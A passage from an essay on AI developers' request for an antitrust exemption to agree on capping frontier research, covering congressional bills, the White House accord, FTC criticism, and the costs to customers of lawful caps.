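This bill would be a poor fit for the four developers' cap. The developers would struggle to show that the cap's only purpose was to reduce a listed risk, because it also covers harmless research and saves them $20 billion a year. The bill suits narrower plans. For example, a June executive order asked developers to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. If several companies wanted to allow 90 days, but none wanted to fall behind by doing so alone, they could agree on the longer period under the bill.

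Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that they had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was no longer in the bill. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so it could still restore the exemption. The Schiff–Banks bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

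As of November, Amodei had offered only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". His preferred limits would require a new statute, and developers can't rely on a bill before it becomes law.

### The administration's answer

The companies requested a broad exemption, which was more than the senators had offered. The administration called the request "moat-digging" in the reply that Law360 reported, accusing the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

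The charge that a limit gives companies a moat fits some limits better than others. A moat protects a company against outsiders, but an exempted agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, and everyone else could do as much research as they liked. A law that also restricted outsiders would be a greater threat to them. The better objection to the exemption is that the members would stop competing with one another. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, gave the administration's reason for leaving the AI market alone. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He noted that there were at least five frontier developers and that one overtook another on some test every week. A research cap would make them overtake one another less often.

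Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that were asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree on limits to AI development. A developer that expected Congress to regulate soon would have little use for an exemption, but the two requests are consistent if regulation is years away. Congress took 20 months to pass the cybersecurity law after the agencies issued guidance on the same subject, and that law was far less controversial than a limit on AI research.

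### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that each company should set up: internal controls on its models, a separate team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

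None of these layers limits research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Its only promise of coordination is that the companies will meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. It also mentions that laws or regulations might follow.

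The president's signature would not protect the companies if they agreed on a research cap at one of those meetings. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that federal officials knew about their buying programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had set out a specific way to obtain immunity and the companies had not used it. Today's counterpart is Section 708, which requires written findings, meetings chaired by officials and a published agreement. The accord has none of those safeguards. Common requirements for auditors should still be fairly safe under the ordinary law on standards.

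The meetings could still help a plaintiff. If several developers cut their research soon after a meeting, their subscribers would ask what the executives had discussed there. Minutes and the presence of an antitrust lawyer would help the companies' defense more than evidence that they had met with the president.

An earlier arrangement is an even weaker defence. On 4 August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. A company can let officials inspect its models without making any agreement with its rivals. But if the framework also settled how long each company would hold back a release, customers and smaller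 developers could not tell.

The US government may still take a larger role. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. It also cites a September poll in which 55% of respondents thought slowing AI development would be good. Amodei, who signed the voluntary pact, called it only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

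### The case for and against an exemption

Felstead wants Congress to protect safety agreements without giving AI companies a general antitrust exemption. One option is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. The companies would have to use an open, time-limited and reviewable process, and Congress could protect them only after specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability. Another option is to copy the cybersecurity law, though this would protect information sharing more clearly than a pause.

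Felstead's concern that fear of a lawsuit deters useful cooperation has some support. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress that because of antitrust concerns, its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation of their models by foreign companies. This shows a need to protect conversations and joint defences, but it has little bearing on spending caps, where the fear is justified because the companies would quite possibly lose in court.

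Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown could be how quickly they are spending investors' money, and that Washington could use existing laws instead.

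Doubts about the companies' motives matter mainly for how to write an exemption. If judges must identify a company's exclusive purpose, there will be long arguments about emails. It is easier to apply a rule that limits what the companies may agree on, and such a rule gives them less to gain if their motives are bad.

Groups that generally favour lighter antitrust enforcement have asked for guidance rather than immunity, and their proposals would not cover a bare cap. ICLE wants the agencies to restore the 20% market-share threshold from the 2000 guidelines and set a 25% threshold for joint research, while keeping the old exception for agreements that are illegal per se. *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) proposes similar protection for joint research, shared infrastructure and safety testing, but not for "naked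 agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". Abbott, formerly the FTC's general counsel, wrote it for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre.

Abbott worries mainly that vague rules stop useful projects, and that nobody notices the products that never appear. A research cap causes the same kind of unseen loss. Someone persuaded by that argument should support clear permission for joint safety tests and treat an agreement to do less research with considerable suspicion.

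An exemption is therefore easiest to justify for a short delay after a specific danger appears, while officials decide what to do. For a lasting limit on research, a statute that binds every developer works better than an exempted agreement, which members can leave whenever the cap begins to hurt them and which does not bind developers that never joined.

### What customers lose under a lawful cap

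A statute changes who is liable, but not how the cap affects the product. In the two-firm example without spillovers, customers lose 363 under a cap of 5 units of research, whether the firms agree on it or a government imposes it.

A legal cap may even harm customers more in practice than the private agreement. Under the private agreement, a firm gains 114 by secretly returning to full research, so the agreement may collapse and customers would get better products again. A government can deter this with a fine well above 114, which makes both the loss to customers and the extra time for safety work more certain.

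Customers also lose their right to compensation. Subscribers who each lose $4 a month to an illegal private cap can sue, but when a statute sets the cap, Congress has decided that they should bear the loss. That may be the right decision if the cap prevents a disaster, but legislators should know roughly how large the loss is before they decide.

The tobacco settlement is a warning that a deal can protect the largest sellers even when governments approve it. The companies immediately raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the settlement's cost. States also passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the settlement to pay money into escrow for each cigarette they sold, which kept them from undercutting the companies inside it. The higher prices did reduce smoking, and the advertising limits had a public purpose.

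### Terms that would reduce the harm

An outside body should choose the level of the cap. The firms can supply evidence but should not have a vote. In the two-firm example, the cap that firms would choose for profit costs customers about 321. If each unit of research harms outsiders by 13.3, the cap that is best for everyone combined costs customers about 184.

Under the Constitution, Congress probably could not let four AI developers choose a limit that binds a fifth. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry.

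An expiry date keeps a limit from outlasting the danger that justified it. Suppose the cap at 5 units lasts five years, and the harm from each unit of research is 20 for the first two years, then falls to 5 because safety methods improve. The cap raises total welfare by 100 a year for two years and lowers it by 125 a year for the next three, a net loss of 175. A cap that ended after two years would produce a gain of 200. The outside body could renew the cap, but only after showing that the danger remained.

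Developers should stay free to set their own prices, choose their customers and add capacity. The simplest way to ensure this is for the statute to protect only compliance with the research limit, so that agreements on subscriptions, discounts or researchers' pay would still be illegal. The law should also let new companies enter without the consent of existing ones and without payments like those the states required from small tobacco companies. A cap set as a share of a company's compute would restrict a start-up with few customers far more than a cap set at a fixed amount.

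The developers don't need to tell one another their commercial plans, because each could report its plans only to the outside body. If the body had to consult them together, officials should set the agenda and keep a record, as they do under Section 708.

These terms have drawbacks. A narrow limit requires more inspectors than a flat one, and developers may delay projects until the limit expires instead of abandoning them. Free entry could also let a new company do the dangerous research that others have given up, so the same safety limit would have to apply to that company once it became capable enough.

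### How a competition authority could review the bill

Competition officials are not well equipped to judge how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they can estimate how much a limit would harm customers. Congress could ask a safety agency to assess the danger and the FTC to assess the limit's effects on prices, quality and market entry. Congress could then compare, for instance, a loss of $480 million a year to ten million subscribers with the reduction in risk that the safety agency expected.

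The OECD's checklist for this kind of review covers whether a law would limit the number of suppliers, their ability or incentive to compete, or customers' choice and information. A research cap by design limits companies' ability to compete. Whether it also keeps out suppliers or weakens price competition depends on details that an authority could suggest changing, such as a licence requirement for newcomers or public reporting of spare capacity.

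The Competition and Markets Authority can already advise British ministers on how a bill would affect competition. In the United States, Congress could borrow the test in Section 708 and require the attorney general to say whether a less restrictive law would achieve the same purpose. The answer need not be binding, but legislators would have to explain why they preferred a flat cap to a waiting period or mandatory tests.

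The FTC could also investigate the companies' motives without suing them. It can order companies to hand over documents for a study, as it did in January 2024 to examine Microsoft, Amazon and Google's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers' forecasts would show how much they expected to save under each level of the cap. If they kept asking for the level that earned them the most even as the evidence of danger changed, Ferguson would have better grounds for doubting them.
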